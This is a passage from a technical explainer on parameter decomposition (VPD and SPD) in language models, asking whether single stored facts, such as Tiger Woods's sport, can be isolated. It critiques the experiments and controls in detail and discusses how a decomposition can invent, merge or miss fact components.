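Some facts could be lost even though the loss differs by only 0.01 between the original model and the full set of subcomponents. An answer whose probability falls from 0.6 to 0.06 adds 2.3 nats to the loss at that token. If such answers accounted for the whole gap, one would occur about every 230 tokens.

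### How much damage remains possible

Bushnaq and colleagues then searched for masks that would break the finished decomposition, using 128 passages and sharing each r across all of them:

| Search steps | KL divergence from the original |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

A model that gave every token in the vocabulary the same probability would have a divergence of at most 10.8, so after 160 steps the masked model is far worse than this uniform model. It must be giving high probability to wrong tokens, even though the search could weaken only pieces that the predictor had marked as at least partly unnecessary. After 20 steps, the model's generated text still isn't complete nonsense.

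How worrying this is depends on what the decomposition is for. The team doesn't want complete robustness, since a strong enough search will always find some interference to exploit, and it doesn't know how much robustness is enough. It suggests looking at the ablations that people would realistically perform. To erase a model's knowledge of biology, for example, someone would remove the subcomponents that matter for biology, and the resulting mask is unlikely to match one that took 320 steps to find.

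Removing one fact would be an even milder intervention. But the fourth condition on a fact-specific component, that removing it does no harm on other inputs, applies to every prompt that doesn't need the fact. VPD's evidence for such a claim is the zeros its predictor assigns, which hold up under typical masks and short searches but not under long searches. Bushnaq and colleagues think much greater robustness is achievable, partly because their search method is fairly primitive.

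### The comparison with transcoders

To compare VPD with transcoders, the team trained per-layer and cross-layer transcoders on the same model and replaced all four MLP layers at once. When trained the usual way, to match each layer's output, the transcoders raised the cross-entropy more than VPD did for a given number of active units. Active units are hard to count fairly because a cross-layer latent writes to several layers and VPD needs separate pieces for W_in and W_out. VPD did better under all three definitions the team tried, including the total number of active parameters.

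However, VPD's training directly rewards good final predictions, while the usual transcoder training doesn't. When Bushnaq and colleagues retrained the transcoders to match the model's final predictions, VPD's advantage disappeared. There are several ways to do this retraining. Each transcoder can receive its input from the original model, or from a model in which transcoders have already replaced the earlier layers and introduced errors, or the team can replace only one layer at a time. These are the increases in cross-entropy for the per-layer transcoders:

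| Method | Tested as trained | Tested in another way |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on original inputs | as low as 0.18 | 2.9–3.5 |
| Trained on inputs with errors | as low as 0.32 | 1.6–2.2 |
| Trained one layer at a time | 0.13–0.19 | 0.56–0.99 |
| VPD | 0.32–0.42 | 0.32–0.42 |

VPD did about equally well on all three tests, none of which exactly matches its training. The best transcoders beat it on the test they were trained for but did much worse on the others, and cross-layer transcoders followed the same pattern. Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that these transcoders partly learn to compensate for one another's errors instead of reproducing what each MLP layer does. This is a good reason for anyone looking for stored facts to distrust a neat latent from a transcoder trained on final predictions, since the latent may partly serve to correct other transcoders' errors.

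VPD was also trained on 13 billion tokens, 26 times as many as each transcoder, and its importance predictor is much larger than a transcoder's simple encoder. It's unclear how much these differences affected the comparison.

The team compared how coherent the units are by giving a language model several passages that activate a unit and one that doesn't, and asking it to pick out the odd one. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time. When the team ignored importances below 0.1, VPD's subcomponents scored about as well as transcoders with the usual training and better than those trained on final predictions. When they counted every importance above zero, VPD scored much lower. The cutoff seems reasonable, since dropping the small importances raises the cross-entropy only from 2.94 to 2.95. But a high score wouldn't show that a unit stores a single fact, because passages about Woods in general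 or golf in general would look coherent too, not just passages about Woods's golf.

Transcoders with the usual training were clearly more consistent across runs than VPD. The team repeated each method from different random starting points and matched each unit with its closest counterpart in another run. The average cosine similarity was 0.81 for per-layer transcoders and 0.61 for cross-layer ones. For VPD, it was 0.52 for read directions, 0.48 for write directions, and 0.28 for whole rank-one matrices, where both directions had to match. The matrix score is still far above the 0.01 for subcomponents before training. Transcoders trained on final predictions were about as inconsistent as VPD.

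Bushnaq and colleagues aren't sure how much this matters, because a network may have many equally good decompositions. It matters quite a lot for a single fact, because if one run produced a golf subcomponent and the next divided the same weights differently, it would be hard to argue that the first had found where the model stores the fact.

### What the subcomponents do

Bushnaq and colleagues had a language model write a short label for each of the 10,000 most active subcomponents, based on passages in which the subcomponent matters. The labels they discuss mostly concern syntax, formatting and types of word. In the second attention layer, for example, one subcomponent is for coordinating conjunctions such as "and" and "but", another for time and place words such as "December" and "South", and another for the openings of texts, particularly scientific papers. One is for the later tokens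 of names and compound words, a label that fits "Woods" after "Tiger" but also thousands of other names.

Some subcomponents have very general functions. A pair in the same layer makes the model attend to recent tokens, and both are necessary at nearly every token. Their weights are spread over several attention heads, the separate units that make up an attention layer, so studying one head at a time would reveal only part of the mechanism.

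Another subcomponent in this layer shows why importance can be more informative than activation. It responds strongly to linking verbs such as "is" and "seems", but in most cases it matters only after "it", "there" or "here", as in "there is". In "they are nice" its activation is still high, but it can be ablated. A golf piece would similarly have to matter only where the model's output depends on Woods's sport.

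The closest thing to a stored fact in the case studies is the association between "princess" and female pronouns. After "The princess lost", the model predicts "her" with a probability of 0.586. Bushnaq and colleagues searched for the smallest set of subcomponents that preserves this prediction, again testing it against damaging masks, and found a set of 150. In the strongest path to "her", MLP subcomponents in the first layer respond at "princess", and attention in the last layer carries the information to "lost". Ablating the last subcomponent on this path changes the top prediction to "his".

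This looks a lot like factual recall in larger models, where early MLP layers add attributes to a name and attention later picks out the relevant one. But the first-layer subcomponent that writes the attribute responds to various female names and other text about women, not just to princesses, and it also matters in some apparently unrelated scientific contexts. Of the five possibilities for the Woods prompt, it is closer to an answer component, like one for golf that is used for every golfer.

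When the team repeated the search without random or damaging masks, only six subcomponents were left. Keeping just these six raised the probability of "her" to 0.895, well above the original model's. They also produced "her" after "The lady lost", so they aren't specific to "princess". But when the team masked the other subcomponents in a damaging way, the probability fell below 0.0005. The six subcomponents can produce the answer, but they can't outweigh the parts of the model that favour other words. The larger set is also incomplete, since the probability falls to 0.443 under damaging masks. A search for the golf fact could go wrong in the same way if it stopped at the first few subcomponents that are enough to produce "golf".

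The same search on "The prince lost" found 160 subcomponents, including 95 of the 150 from the princess prompt at the same positions, so the two prompts share most of the subcomponents used to choose the pronoun. A search on the prince prompt without adversarial masks found six subcomponents. When the team ran the princess prompt with those six, the model predicted "his".

In another case study, the model assigns a probability of 0.547 to a closing angle bracket after "< u , v". Removing one subcomponent from the third MLP layer and one from the fourth lowers this to 0.046. The model then mostly predicts other closing symbols, so it still seems to detect that something needs closing. The two subcomponents are fairly specific to a symbol and its uses, rather than to a fact about the world. Bushnaq and colleagues were struck by how many of the 10,000 subcomponents deal with closing brackets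 and similar symbols. They suggest that this may be one of the few tasks easy enough for such a small model to do well.

A researcher at Goodfire later used the same decomposition to test whether a single subcomponent could control a whole language. Of 16 subcomponents that seemed most relevant to German, only one had a label that mentioned German alone. Changing the multiplier on that subcomponent reduced the model's predictions of German text to the level of random guessing and raised the loss on English by less than 0.1 nats. Predictions of French and Spanish barely changed, but predictions of Italian got worse, and the subcomponent also responds to Italian. The best multiplier was negative, so the edit reversed the subcomponent instead of removing it. Yona and colleagues similarly applied a negative multiplier to the Obama neuron. Changing one number gave impressive control over German,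 but a language is much broader than a single fact.

### Where the facts might be

Neither the VPD paper nor Goodfire's *Paper Summary* reports a subcomponent for a single fact. The summary mentions that Paris is the capital of France, but only as an example of knowledge a model should not need on unrelated prompts. Bushnaq and colleagues mention a lookup for the Eiffel Tower's city, also as a hypothetical example.

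There is reason to doubt that a thorough search of this decomposition would find many subcomponents that each store a single fact. At 2 bits per parameter, the 28 million decomposed weights could store at most 5.6 million facts of 10 bits each. Even 1% of that would be 56,000 facts, more than five times the number of subcomponents in use. Most facts would then have to share subcomponents, unless they are stored in the remainder or the embeddings. The number in use stayed about the same when the team provided up to four times as many subcomponents, so a shortage of available subcomponents doesn't explain why so few are used.

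The definition of "in use" could also exclude subcomponents that store rare facts. A subcomponent counts as in use if its average importance is above one in a million. One that the model fully needs exactly once in a million tokens is at that threshold, and anything rarer counts as dead. But Bushnaq and colleagues usually see a sharp gap between live and dead subcomponents, so the threshold is unlikely to exclude many rare ones.

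VPD's training may include too few examples of each fact. A fact that appears once in a million tokens comes up about 13,000 times over the 13 billion tokens of training, compared with 614,000 times for each function in SPD's toy network with 100 functions.

Bushnaq and colleagues propose running VPD on a narrow selection of text, which would recover only the subcomponents relevant to that text and might take much less compute. This could also make up for the rarity of individual facts. In a collection of sentences about athletes, Woods's sport and birthplace could repeatedly appear in the same batch, and the frequency penalty would then favor separating them.

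## A test on two sports facts in GPT-2

In November 2025, before VPD existed, Christensen and Smith ran SPD on GPT-2 small, a 12-layer language model, using only two sentences: "Kobe Bryant plays the sport of basketball" and "Tiger Woods plays the sport of golf". GPT-2 predicts the last word of both correctly. This seems to be the only published attempt to find single facts with parameter decomposition. They found three rank-one pieces in the first MLP layer that matter for naming the two sports. It is much less clear whether those pieces store facts about sport or just help the model recognise the two names.

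### Adapting SPD to two sentences

Christensen and Smith split each matrix into 768 subcomponents, which is also the highest rank any matrix in GPT-2 small can have. They trained for 20,000 steps with both sentences in every batch and no other text. According to their settings, the losses covered the predictions at every token, not only the last. GPT-2 splits "Kobe" into "K" and "obe", so a subcomponent at "obe" could count as important only because it helps predict "Bryant".

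Christensen and Smith also designed a new predictor of causal importance. It has a small attention layer that uses information from the other tokens, since the same word may matter more in one place than another. They tested it on a two-layer toy transformer that finds an earlier copy of a marker token and repeats whatever followed it. The decomposition recovered the expected two steps. It used one subcomponent in each of five attention matrices and 11 in the sixth, which has to carry the identity of one of 128 tokens.

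The decomposed toy model's output matched the original's almost perfectly (KL divergence of about 0.0001), but the attention patterns in its first layer differed by 0.385. This may be harmless, since attention at most positions doesn't affect the answer in this task. For GPT-2, however, the published settings list a simpler predictor, which receives only the full activation vector at one token.

Because the text is only two sentences, it needs only a small part of GPT-2, and training can use the rest to build a shortcut. For example, a few subcomponents in the last layer could learn to write "golf" directly, which would let training mark nearly everything in the earlier layers as unneeded. The decomposition would then be very sparse but would not show how GPT-2 recalls the sport. Christensen and Smith often saw signs of this, with more active subcomponents in the last layer than it should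 need and very few elsewhere.

Their remedy was to add reconstruction losses that apply masks to only some of the layers. At each step they pick a random set of layers M and compute

D(f(x; masked weights in M, original weights elsewhere), f(x; original weights))

where f is the model and D is the KL divergence. One version sets each mask equal to the predicted importance, and another draws the masks at random as in SPD. A shortcut in the last layer fails whenever M contains the emptied earlier layers but not the last one. It can also clash with layers that still have their original weights. Christensen and Smith gave these partial losses 100 times the weight of the ones that mask every layer, and VPD later masked random selections of matrices too.

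The partial losses may also have influenced where the fact seemed to be. If several layers contribute to "golf", those with their original weights can often compensate for a masked one, so training puts less pressure on keeping the relevant subcomponents in any one layer. This compensation would fail for a layer that the others can't replace, and in GPT-2 small the first MLP layer is very hard to replace.

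### Suppressing three pieces

After training, 96 subcomponents were active across the two sentences. Christensen and Smith describe this as a 99% reduction compared with the whole model. However, an attention layer with no active query or key subcomponents still has an effect, because it spreads its attention evenly. They don't report how closely the 96 subcomponents reproduce GPT-2's predictions.

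Three subcomponents in the first MLP layer were active in only one of the sentences. Two belonged to the Bryant sentence, at the tokens "obe" and "Bryant", and one to the Woods sentence, at "Woods". To find out whether the original model depends on them, Christensen and Smith edited its weights:

W_new = W − Σₖ (ûₖᵀ W v̂ₖ) ûₖ v̂ₖᵀ

Here ûₖ and v̂ₖ are the write and read directions of subcomponent k, scaled to length one. The number in brackets measures how strongly the whole matrix connects v̂ₖ to ûₖ. When the sum has only one term, the edit sets this connection to exactly zero.

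The edit can remove more than the subcomponent. Suppose a matrix stores golf for both Woods and Rory McIlroy as v_golf(k_Woods + k_McIlroy)ᵀ, where all the vectors have length one and the two keys have a dot product of 0.5. The score for golf is then 1.5 for both players. Subtracting only the Woods term lowers it to 0.5 for Woods and 1 for McIlroy, while the projection lowers it to 0 for Woods and 0.75 for McIlroy. So even if the edit removes "golf", the subcomponent may have supplied only part of the signal.

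Suppressing these directions made GPT-2 considerably less likely to name the right sport, and the effect was largely confined to the sentence that the pieces came from. Christensen and Smith chart the size of the drops but give no numbers. For Bryant, the drop was largest when they suppressed a direction at both "obe" and "Bryant". They suggest that "Kobe" is strongly associated with basketball by itself, whereas "Tiger" usually isn't a name.

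They also tried the edits on 100 other statements written by GPT-5 and found that unrelated examples were mostly unaffected. Of the 30 statements they published, two give an athlete's sport: Serena Williams is a tennis player and Cristiano Ronaldo is a soccer player. Others include who painted the Mona Lisa and "The Great Wall of China is in China", which requires little recall because the answer is in the wall's name. None of the 30 contains "obe", "Bryant" or "Woods".

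Finally, Christensen and Smith reversed the question and found that the edited model still completed "The most famous athlete in golf is" with "Tiger Woods". They take this to mean that they had suppressed only the link from the athlete to the sport, consistent with Meng and colleagues' finding that ROME changes a fact in only one direction.

But "Woods" doesn't appear in the reversed prompt, so the model would give the same answer even if the edit had removed everything it associates with "Woods" when reading that name. The reversed question therefore doesn't show whether the edit removed a piece for the golf fact or a piece for the name.

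### What two sentences leave open

Both sentences use the words "plays the sport of", so a piece for the relation should be active in both. Looking for pieces that are active in only one sentence is therefore a reasonable way to exclude those for the relation. But the sentences differ in their names, athletes and answers all at once, so a piece that is active only in the Woods sentence could still be for the token "Woods", for Tiger Woods as a person, or for golfers in general.

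Two sentences also put very little constraint on the decomposition. They contain fewer than 20 tokens, and each matrix has 768 subcomponents. Let xₜ be the input to a matrix W at token t. We can take the outputs Wx₁, Wx₂ and so on as the first write directions, then add any other directions that complete a basis for W's possible outputs. As long as none of the outputs is a combination of the others, W determines all the read directions, and at every token t they satisfy

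vₜ·xₜ = 1 and vₛ·xₜ = 0 for every other subcomponent s

Each token then has one subcomponent that produces the matrix's entire output at that token. The others contribute exactly zero there, so masking them doesn't change the output. All the subcomponents together add up exactly to W. We could decompose almost any matrix this way, whatever it stores.

Masking normally exposes invented components like these because they interfere with one another when the examples greatly outnumber the dimensions. With fewer than 20 tokens, there are enough dimensions for the components not to interfere at all. Bushnaq and colleagues object in the VPD paper that Christensen and Smith didn't test their decomposition against adversarial masks, but on these two sentences a useless decomposition could pass that test too.

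If the "Woods" subcomponent in the first MLP layer came from such a token-by-token split, suppressing it would remove much of what the layer normally writes for that token. The probability of "golf" would probably fall, while the Bryant sentence and most facts about other people and places would hardly change. The reversed question would still work. These effects would match everything Christensen and Smith report, even though no subcomponent would be specific to golf.

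The actual decomposition isn't this extreme throughout the model. GPT-2 small has at least 48 attention and MLP matrices, so 96 active subcomponents average at most two per matrix, and many tokens must share a subcomponent or have none. But we would expect a separate subcomponent for each of the three name tokens wherever the model's predictions depend most on telling the names apart.

### Does the fact begin in the first layer?

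Christensen and Smith argue that some facts originate as early as the first MLP layer, which they number layer 0. Besides the suppression experiments, they ran causal tracing on both sentences, which suggested that the fact could be edited in any of MLP layers 0 to 5. They think attention then moves the information to later tokens.

Like Hase and colleagues, they don't think that a successful edit shows where the model stores a fact. By the later layers, the residual stream may already contain "basketball", and the edit may only change it to "football". To test this, they zeroed whole MLP layers, one at a time, on the Bryant sentence. The layer where editing works best turned out to be unnecessary, which in their view shows "conclusively that the fact does not live there".

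That conclusion is too strong, because the same thing would happen if several layers stored the fact. If four layers each added 1 to the score of "basketball" and the only alternative had a score of 0, the probability of "basketball" would be 0.982 with all four layers, 0.953 with any three, and 0.5 with none. Zeroing one layer at a time would suggest that none of them matters much. The experiment does show that the model doesn't depend on that one layer alone for this fact.

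*Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) reports a similar pattern in the same model on a different task, which was to work out which of two people received something. Removing any single MLP layer after the first made little difference. Removing all 11 of those later layers together reversed the model's preference between the names, and so did removing the first layer alone. Deleting 11 layers would disrupt almost any ability, so this is weak evidence about where GPT-2 stores anything. But it shows that a group of layers can matter even when removing any one of them has little effect.

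The zeroing test can't support the claim about the first layer either. Zeroing layer 0 reduced the probability of "basketball" to zero, but Christensen and Smith acknowledge that this destroys the model. GPT-2 small uses its first MLP layer to help represent tokens. *Copy Suppression* (2023) reports that when the original token embeddings were deleted from the residual stream immediately after this layer, the model's loss on 3,000 documents was 3.044, compared with 3.047 normally. The later layers must therefore be able to identify tokens from what the first layer adds to the stream.

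Other work on the same model is consistent with this. *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation* (2023) found the first MLP layer highly important for continuing sequences such as "1 2 3", and suggests that it may act as a further embedding. In *Uncovering Intermediate Variables in Transformers using Circuit Probing* (2023), ablating the circuits for whether a word is singular or plural did the most damage in this layer. The layer probably matters in all these cases because most tasks depend on knowing which words are in the prompt, not because it stores number sequences, grammar and the careers of athletes.

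The same problem affects causal tracing. If the first MLP layer represents the name, restoring its output gives later layers the person's identity, from which they can retrieve the sport as usual. Restoring the embeddings would undo the damage completely, but this would not show that the embedding of "Bryant" stores the sport.

Some information about sport could still be present this early, as it was in Pythia. A more direct test in GPT-2 would be to train a simple classifier, like the one the Google DeepMind team used in Pythia, to predict other athletes' sports from the residual stream just after the first MLP layer. We could then check what it predicts for Woods before and after the edit. If it predicted golf before the edit but not after, we would have much stronger evidence that the first layer stores at least part of the fact. It would be even easier to check which tokens the piece's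 write direction promotes, though a direction this early in the model may not resemble any output token.

### The missing controls

The three pieces do best on two of the five conditions for a fact-specific component. They come from a decomposition that training pushed hard to add up to GPT-2's weights, and the edits changed those weights directly. GPT-2 also seems to rely on them to recall the facts, at least in these two sentences. For Bryant, the component would have to include pieces at two tokens, and even VPD's grouping algorithm wouldn't join those pieces.

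There is no evidence that the components are needed when the prompts are worded differently. If they represent the names rather than the facts, they would probably pass that test easily, because most ways of asking about Tiger Woods include "Woods". The evidence that removing them is harmless elsewhere comes from prompts that removing a name component wouldn't affect either.

It is also unclear whether the rank-one pieces contain more than the facts require. One piece can still write California along with golf, and because the training text covers only sport, nothing in training pushes SPD to separate the two.

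A few more prompts would narrow this down considerably. The table lists the result that each control should give if the piece at "Woods" stores only the golf fact:

| Control | Expected result | Reported? |
|---|---|---|
| Bryant's sport | No change | Yes |
| Unrelated facts | No change | Yes, on 100 statements |
| The most famous athlete in golf | No change | Yes |
| Woods's nationality or birthplace | No change | No |
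| James Woods's profession | No change | No |
| Other golfers' sport | No change | Not in the 30 published statements |
| Woods's sport in other words | "Golf" becomes less likely | No |
| Equally large edits at "Woods" | "Golf" stays likely | No |

Damage where the table lists no change would suggest that the piece is used for the person, the name token or the answer instead. For Bryant, the test could include prompts about his team and about other basketball players. GPT-2 small is a weak model and may already get some of these facts wrong, so a fair test would first require finding several that it completes correctly.

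Random directions would be a weak control for the comparison with equally large edits. If they were put into the projection formula, the number in brackets would typically be about the size of a single entry of W, so the edit would remove almost nothing and any real subcomponent would seem important by comparison. A stricter control would keep the read direction for "Woods" and remove an equally large contribution in a different write direction. If that damaged "golf" just as much, the original result would mainly show how sensitive the model is to changes at the name and would be only weak evidence about golf.

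Work on other tasks shows that a circuit can pass or fail such a comparison. In the grammar experiments in *Uncovering Intermediate Variables in Transformers using Circuit Probing*, a circuit for subject-verb agreement passed because ablating it destroyed the model's performance, while ablating random circuits of the same size had little effect.

VPD's subcomponents failed a comparable test in the same layer where Christensen and Smith found their pieces. In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) decomposed W_in in the first layer of GPT-2 small into 24,576 subcomponents, using 2 billion tokens of text. They chose a feature that a separate sparse autoencoder had identified in the matrix's output, and removed the subcomponents that seemed to affect it most. They divided the change in that feature by the change in the other features, and compared this ratio with the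 ratio after removing the same number of random subcomponents.

For VPD, the chosen subcomponents were only 0.9 times as selective as random ones, so choosing them gave no benefit. For Cao and colleagues' own method, which ties each weight component to an activation feature, the chosen components were 3.1 times as selective. The test favours methods like theirs, which learn to reproduce the matrix's immediate output, over VPD, which learns to preserve the model's final predictions. It also concerns activation features rather than facts, and VPD rather than SPD. The result doesn't show that the pieces for Woods and Bryant would fail, but it makes the missing comparison a more serious omission.

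## How a decomposition can invent, merge or miss fact components

The three components that Christensen and Smith found in GPT-2 might store facts about sport, or SPD might have invented them to fit two sentences. A decomposition can also merge facts that the model stores separately, or miss a fact that comes up too rarely. These errors need different remedies, which can conflict, because a test strict enough to expose every invented component may also reject real ones.

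### A component for every input

Bushnaq and colleagues illustrate invention with an extreme form of the loophole that lets separately trained experts pass as components. For every input x in the training text, they imagine inventing a low-rank set of weights θₓ that gives the same output on x as the whole model, with an importance of 1 on x and 0 on all other inputs. A leftover component, θ_rest, makes the components sum to the model's weights and has an importance of 0 everywhere. The result is only a lookup table of the training text, so it can't be used to predict what the model will do with a new sentence.

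To see how masks expose the lookup table, suppose a layer stores the sports of Tiger Woods and 300 basketball players. All athletes' keys share an "athlete" direction, so Woods's key overlaps with each basketball player's key by 0.1. This overlap doesn't cause errors in the model, because the basketball score depends on another direction that only the basketball players' keys contain. The lookup table doesn't use that direction and instead has a separate component v_basketball kᵢᵀ for each player. On Woods's key, these components add 300 × 0.1 = 30 to the basketball score, so θ_rest has to subtract 30.

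| Components left on with the Woods component | Golf | Basketball |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 |
| All | 1 | 0 |
| The 300 players | 1 | 30 |
| The 300 players and half of θ_rest | 1 | 15 |

The model gives the right answer if we remove all the supposedly unneeded components or keep them all. The fault appears only when we remove some and keep others. In this example, random masks are enough to find it, without an adversary. They reduce the players' total to about 15 and multiply the −30 by a random number r, so basketball scores about 15 − 30r. This is higher than golf's score in almost half of all draws.

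Bushnaq and colleagues have a further reason for testing combinations, which is that they want to add up explanations of single inputs. Let S₁ be the components that the model needs for one sentence x₁, and S₂ those it needs for another. If unneeded components really are removable in any combination, then

f(x₁ | S₁) ≈ f(x₁ | S₁ and S₂ together)

We could then study Woods and Kobe Bryant separately and combine the two accounts into one that works for both athletes. With the lookup table, combining the accounts of Woods and the 300 players would wrongly label Woods as a basketball player.

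Masking can rule out invented components only if they interfere with one another. On two short sentences, GPT-2 has enough spare dimensions for these components to avoid any interference, so masking on those sentences alone can't rule them out.

### Feature splitting

Feature splitting is a milder kind of invention, in which a wider transcoder replaces a general latent with several narrower ones. In the extreme case, every input would get its own latent.

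A parameter decomposition could similarly split one mechanism into many subcomponents. Suppose a mechanism works in a plane, so describing it takes two rank-one subcomponents. To use only one at a time, a decomposition could instead fill the plane with many narrow subcomponents, each aligned with one activation vector from the training text, and mark only the matching one as needed. This works if the rest are all off. But when random masks turn many of them partly on, the output becomes too large and points in the wrong direction.

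Bushnaq and colleagues tested whether VPD avoids splitting. They ran it with half, one, two and four times the usual number of subcomponents (19,456 to 155,648) and counted those active at least once per million tokens. The count stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, and the sparsity and accuracy of the decompositions hardly changed. By contrast, transcoders with about 4,000 and 32,000 latents used nearly all their latents at both sizes.

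The number of used subcomponents depends on the definition of "used". In the main decomposition, which is the run at the usual size, 9,972 subcomponents have an average importance above one in a million. Another definition that sounds similar gives a count that differs by about 3,000.

A second test compared the directions that the units write. Of the latents in the smaller per-layer transcoder, 57.0% had more than one close match (cosine similarity above 0.5) in the larger one. For VPD, the figure was 2.7% between the smallest and largest runs. This test is weaker evidence than the flat count because, even between VPD runs that differ only in their random starting point, the best match for a write direction has an average similarity of just 0.48. Many subcomponents may have no close match, let alone two.

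SPD once appeared to split a mechanism. When Bushnaq and colleagues set its importance penalty too high, it broke the single rank-50 component in a toy network's W_out into about 100 pieces. When they announced VPD, they explained that this was mostly due to a mathematical mistake. The function that produced the importances could go slightly below zero, which allowed negative masks, and a negative mask reverses a piece instead of removing it. After they corrected the function, most of the splitting disappeared.

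Splitting a latent can be correct for stored facts. Suppose a larger dictionary replaces one golf latent with separate latents for Woods and Rory McIlroy. Both write "golf", so a comparison of write directions would count this as splitting. But if the model stores the two facts as separate outer products, the larger dictionary is more accurate. If the model instead reads "golf" from a direction that all golfers' keys share, the decomposition has invented the separate latents. We can't tell which is right from the number of latents, so we would have to look at how the original weights respond to each name.

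### Several circuits in one rank-one matrix

Merging is harder to notice than invention because a merged component can pass every ablation test. Bushnaq and colleagues take their example from *Ping pong computation in superposition*, which describes a network that stores many small circuits and uses exactly one at a time.

The design divides each layer into blocks of neurons, and each pair of blocks (i, j) identifies one circuit. The data start in block i. A strong negative bias then switches off every block in the next layer except j, so only the weights from block i to block j matter, and these form the circuit's first layer. For the second layer, the data go back from j to i, and they keep alternating between the two blocks until the circuit has finished. Extra neurons keep track of which pair is in use.

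The circuits don't interfere because the unused blocks are exactly zero. One test of an early version used a single layer with 16,384 random circuits, each eight neurons wide. The layer had 1,024 neurons for the blocks and 256 to keep track of the pair.

Bushnaq and colleagues consider a small version with 64 rank-one circuits in layers of width 21. The circuits come in groups of eight that start from the same neurons or end at the same ones. Let eᵢ be the vector with a 1 for neuron i and 0 for every other neuron. A circuit from neuron i to neuron j, with weight wᵢⱼ, is the matrix wᵢⱼ eⱼeᵢᵀ. Adding up the eight circuits that end at neuron j gives

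eⱼ(w₁ⱼe₁ + w₂ⱼe₂ + … + w₈ⱼe₈)ᵀ

which is again a rank-one matrix. Eight such matrices can therefore replace the 64 circuits.

The merged matrices meet the masking requirements. They add up to the weights, and the model needs each matrix exactly when it needs one of the eight circuits inside that matrix. Merging also doesn't change a penalty on the number of active subcomponents, because only one circuit runs at a time.

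VPD's frequency penalty favours separating the eight circuits, as it favours separating golfers who share an answer. Separating the circuits does not harm the output, because the seven unused ones read from neurons whose activations are zero.

A decomposition can merge facts that share an output or a key. It can combine different golfers' sports into one component because they all have the output "golf", or combine Tiger Woods's sport and birthplace because both start from his key.

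Bushnaq and colleagues arrived at the frequency penalty mainly by trial and error, but they also give an argument from description length. Writing down a subcomponent requires rounding its numbers, which causes a small error on every token that uses it. To keep the total error below a fixed limit, a subcomponent that the model uses more often needs more precise numbers. If the error on each token grows with the square of the rounding, using a subcomponent four times as often requires one more bit of precision per number. The description length therefore grows with use roughly as the logarithm in the penalty does.

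If the coefficient is too low, VPD tends to return fewer subcomponents that each do several unrelated jobs. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest starting at half the coefficient of the importance penalty. However, they aren't confident that the penalty has the best form, and they say nobody has a general measure of how simple a subcomponent is.

No setting of the coefficient would separate two facts that the model always uses together, because one subcomponent for both would have half the penalty of two. In the discussion of Bushnaq and colleagues' announcement, one of VPD's developers said similarly that the method would have trouble with several circuits in a layer that are all active at every token. The developer thought it should be able to separate circuits that are very common but not always active, if the optimisation works well enough.

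### Facts too rare to count

A reader in the same discussion thought that methods like VPD rely on each component mattering for only a few tokens. The reader was more interested in deception circuits, which they guessed a model might use on one token in 10,000 rather than one in 10 million. Most facts about minor athletes are probably used at a rate much closer to one in 10 million.

The table shows what happens to a subcomponent for such a fact if VPD finds it and the subcomponent has an importance of 1 whenever the fact comes up:

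| The model needs the fact once per | Average importance | Occurrences in VPD's training | Counts as used? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 tokens | 0.00001 | 131,000 | Yes |
| 1 million tokens | 0.000001 | 13,100 | Borderline |
| 10 million tokens | 0.0000001 | 1,310 | No |
| 100 million tokens | 0.00000001 | 131 | No |

A subcomponent that the model needs once in 10 million tokens is ten times too rare for either definition of "used".

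This makes the flat count much less informative about facts. Suppose the model stores 50,000 facts that each come up once in 10 million tokens. The run with 19,456 subcomponents has too few for each fact to have its own, but the run with 155,648 has enough. Even if the larger run had found all 50,000, its count would still be between 6,500 and 7,000.

The other measurements would not reveal the difference either. The model would use one of these facts about once every 200 tokens, so the average number of active subcomponents would rise by only 0.005, from about 205. If the smaller run missed all the facts, and each missing fact cut the probability of the right answer by a factor of ten, the average loss would rise by about 0.012 nats. The main decomposition already adds 0.23 nats to the loss when it keeps only the subcomponents with an importance above zero.

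This conclusion about rare facts is an inference from the thresholds Bushnaq and colleagues used, and they don't draw it themselves. It doesn't undermine their evidence that VPD avoids splitting mechanisms the model uses often. But the flat count can't show that VPD has found all the facts in the model, or that the model has no separate components for rare ones.

The sharp gap usually reported between live and dead subcomponents doesn't help much either, because the recommended way to find it is to average importances over one batch. A training-size batch has 32,768 tokens, so a fact that comes up once in 10 million tokens is absent from about 304 batches out of 305, and its subcomponent would look dead in all of those. Lowering the threshold would help only with a much larger sample. A 95% chance of seeing the subcomponent active even once would require 30 million tokens.

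We would also have trouble recognising a rare subcomponent if it survived, because the automatic labels cover only the 10,000 most frequently active subcomponents. The rest are active too rarely to supply enough examples.

More likely, VPD trains on too few occurrences to learn most of these subcomponents. The fact could then remain inside a broader subcomponent, or the masked model could get it wrong. Either way, finding no component for the fact doesn't show that the model has none.

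A better test would be to run VPD at several sizes on a narrow selection of text, such as thousands of sentences about different athletes, and count the subcomponents that matter for only one athlete. If that number grew with the size of the decomposition, VPD could be finding more facts or inventing them. To tell which, we could mask the new subcomponents in various combinations on athlete sentences that were not used in training.

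### What a strict adversary does to real facts

Testing every combination sounds like the safest way to catch inventions. But some real fact components would fail it, as the outer-product memory shows. Take a memory with d = 768 and 28,000 facts, just under its capacity, and treat each fact's outer product as a component. On Woods's key, the golf component gives "golf" a score of about 1. Each of the other components changes a given wrong answer's score by around 1/768, equally often up or down, and with all of them on the total is typically about 0.22. Random masks between 0 and 1 reduce this to

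√(28,000/3)/768 ≈ 0.13

The highest of the thousands of wrong answers would usually reach only about 0.57, so "golf" is still the top answer. The true components pass the random test easily.

An adversary can pick one wrong answer and keep only the components that raise its score. This leaves about half of them, and nothing cancels:

28,000/(π × 768) ≈ 11.6

The wrong answer now beats "golf" by more than 10. The adversary doesn't need to remove that many components. If it starts from the complete memory and removes the most helpful ones first, removing fewer than 200 is typically enough to bring a chosen wrong answer level with "golf".

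If a method had to withstand this adversary, which is the strictest test, it would get a lower penalty for a decomposition that doesn't separate the facts at all than for the true components. With the true components, it would have to mark at least two thirds of the 28,000 facts as necessary for recalling Woods's sport to keep every wrong answer below "golf". It could instead split the matrix into 768 pieces, such as those from an SVD, and keep all of them active for every input. The penalty for 768 active pieces is far lower than for 18,000 or more.

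Other kinds of circuits have the same problem. *Circuits in Superposition 2* analyses networks that hold T circuits, each d neurons wide, in layers of width D. When a circuit isn't in use, its neurons are silent but its weights are still in the matrix, so noise from the active circuits can pass through them and return in the next layer. If z circuits are active at once, the typical error is proportional to

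√(zTd²/D²)

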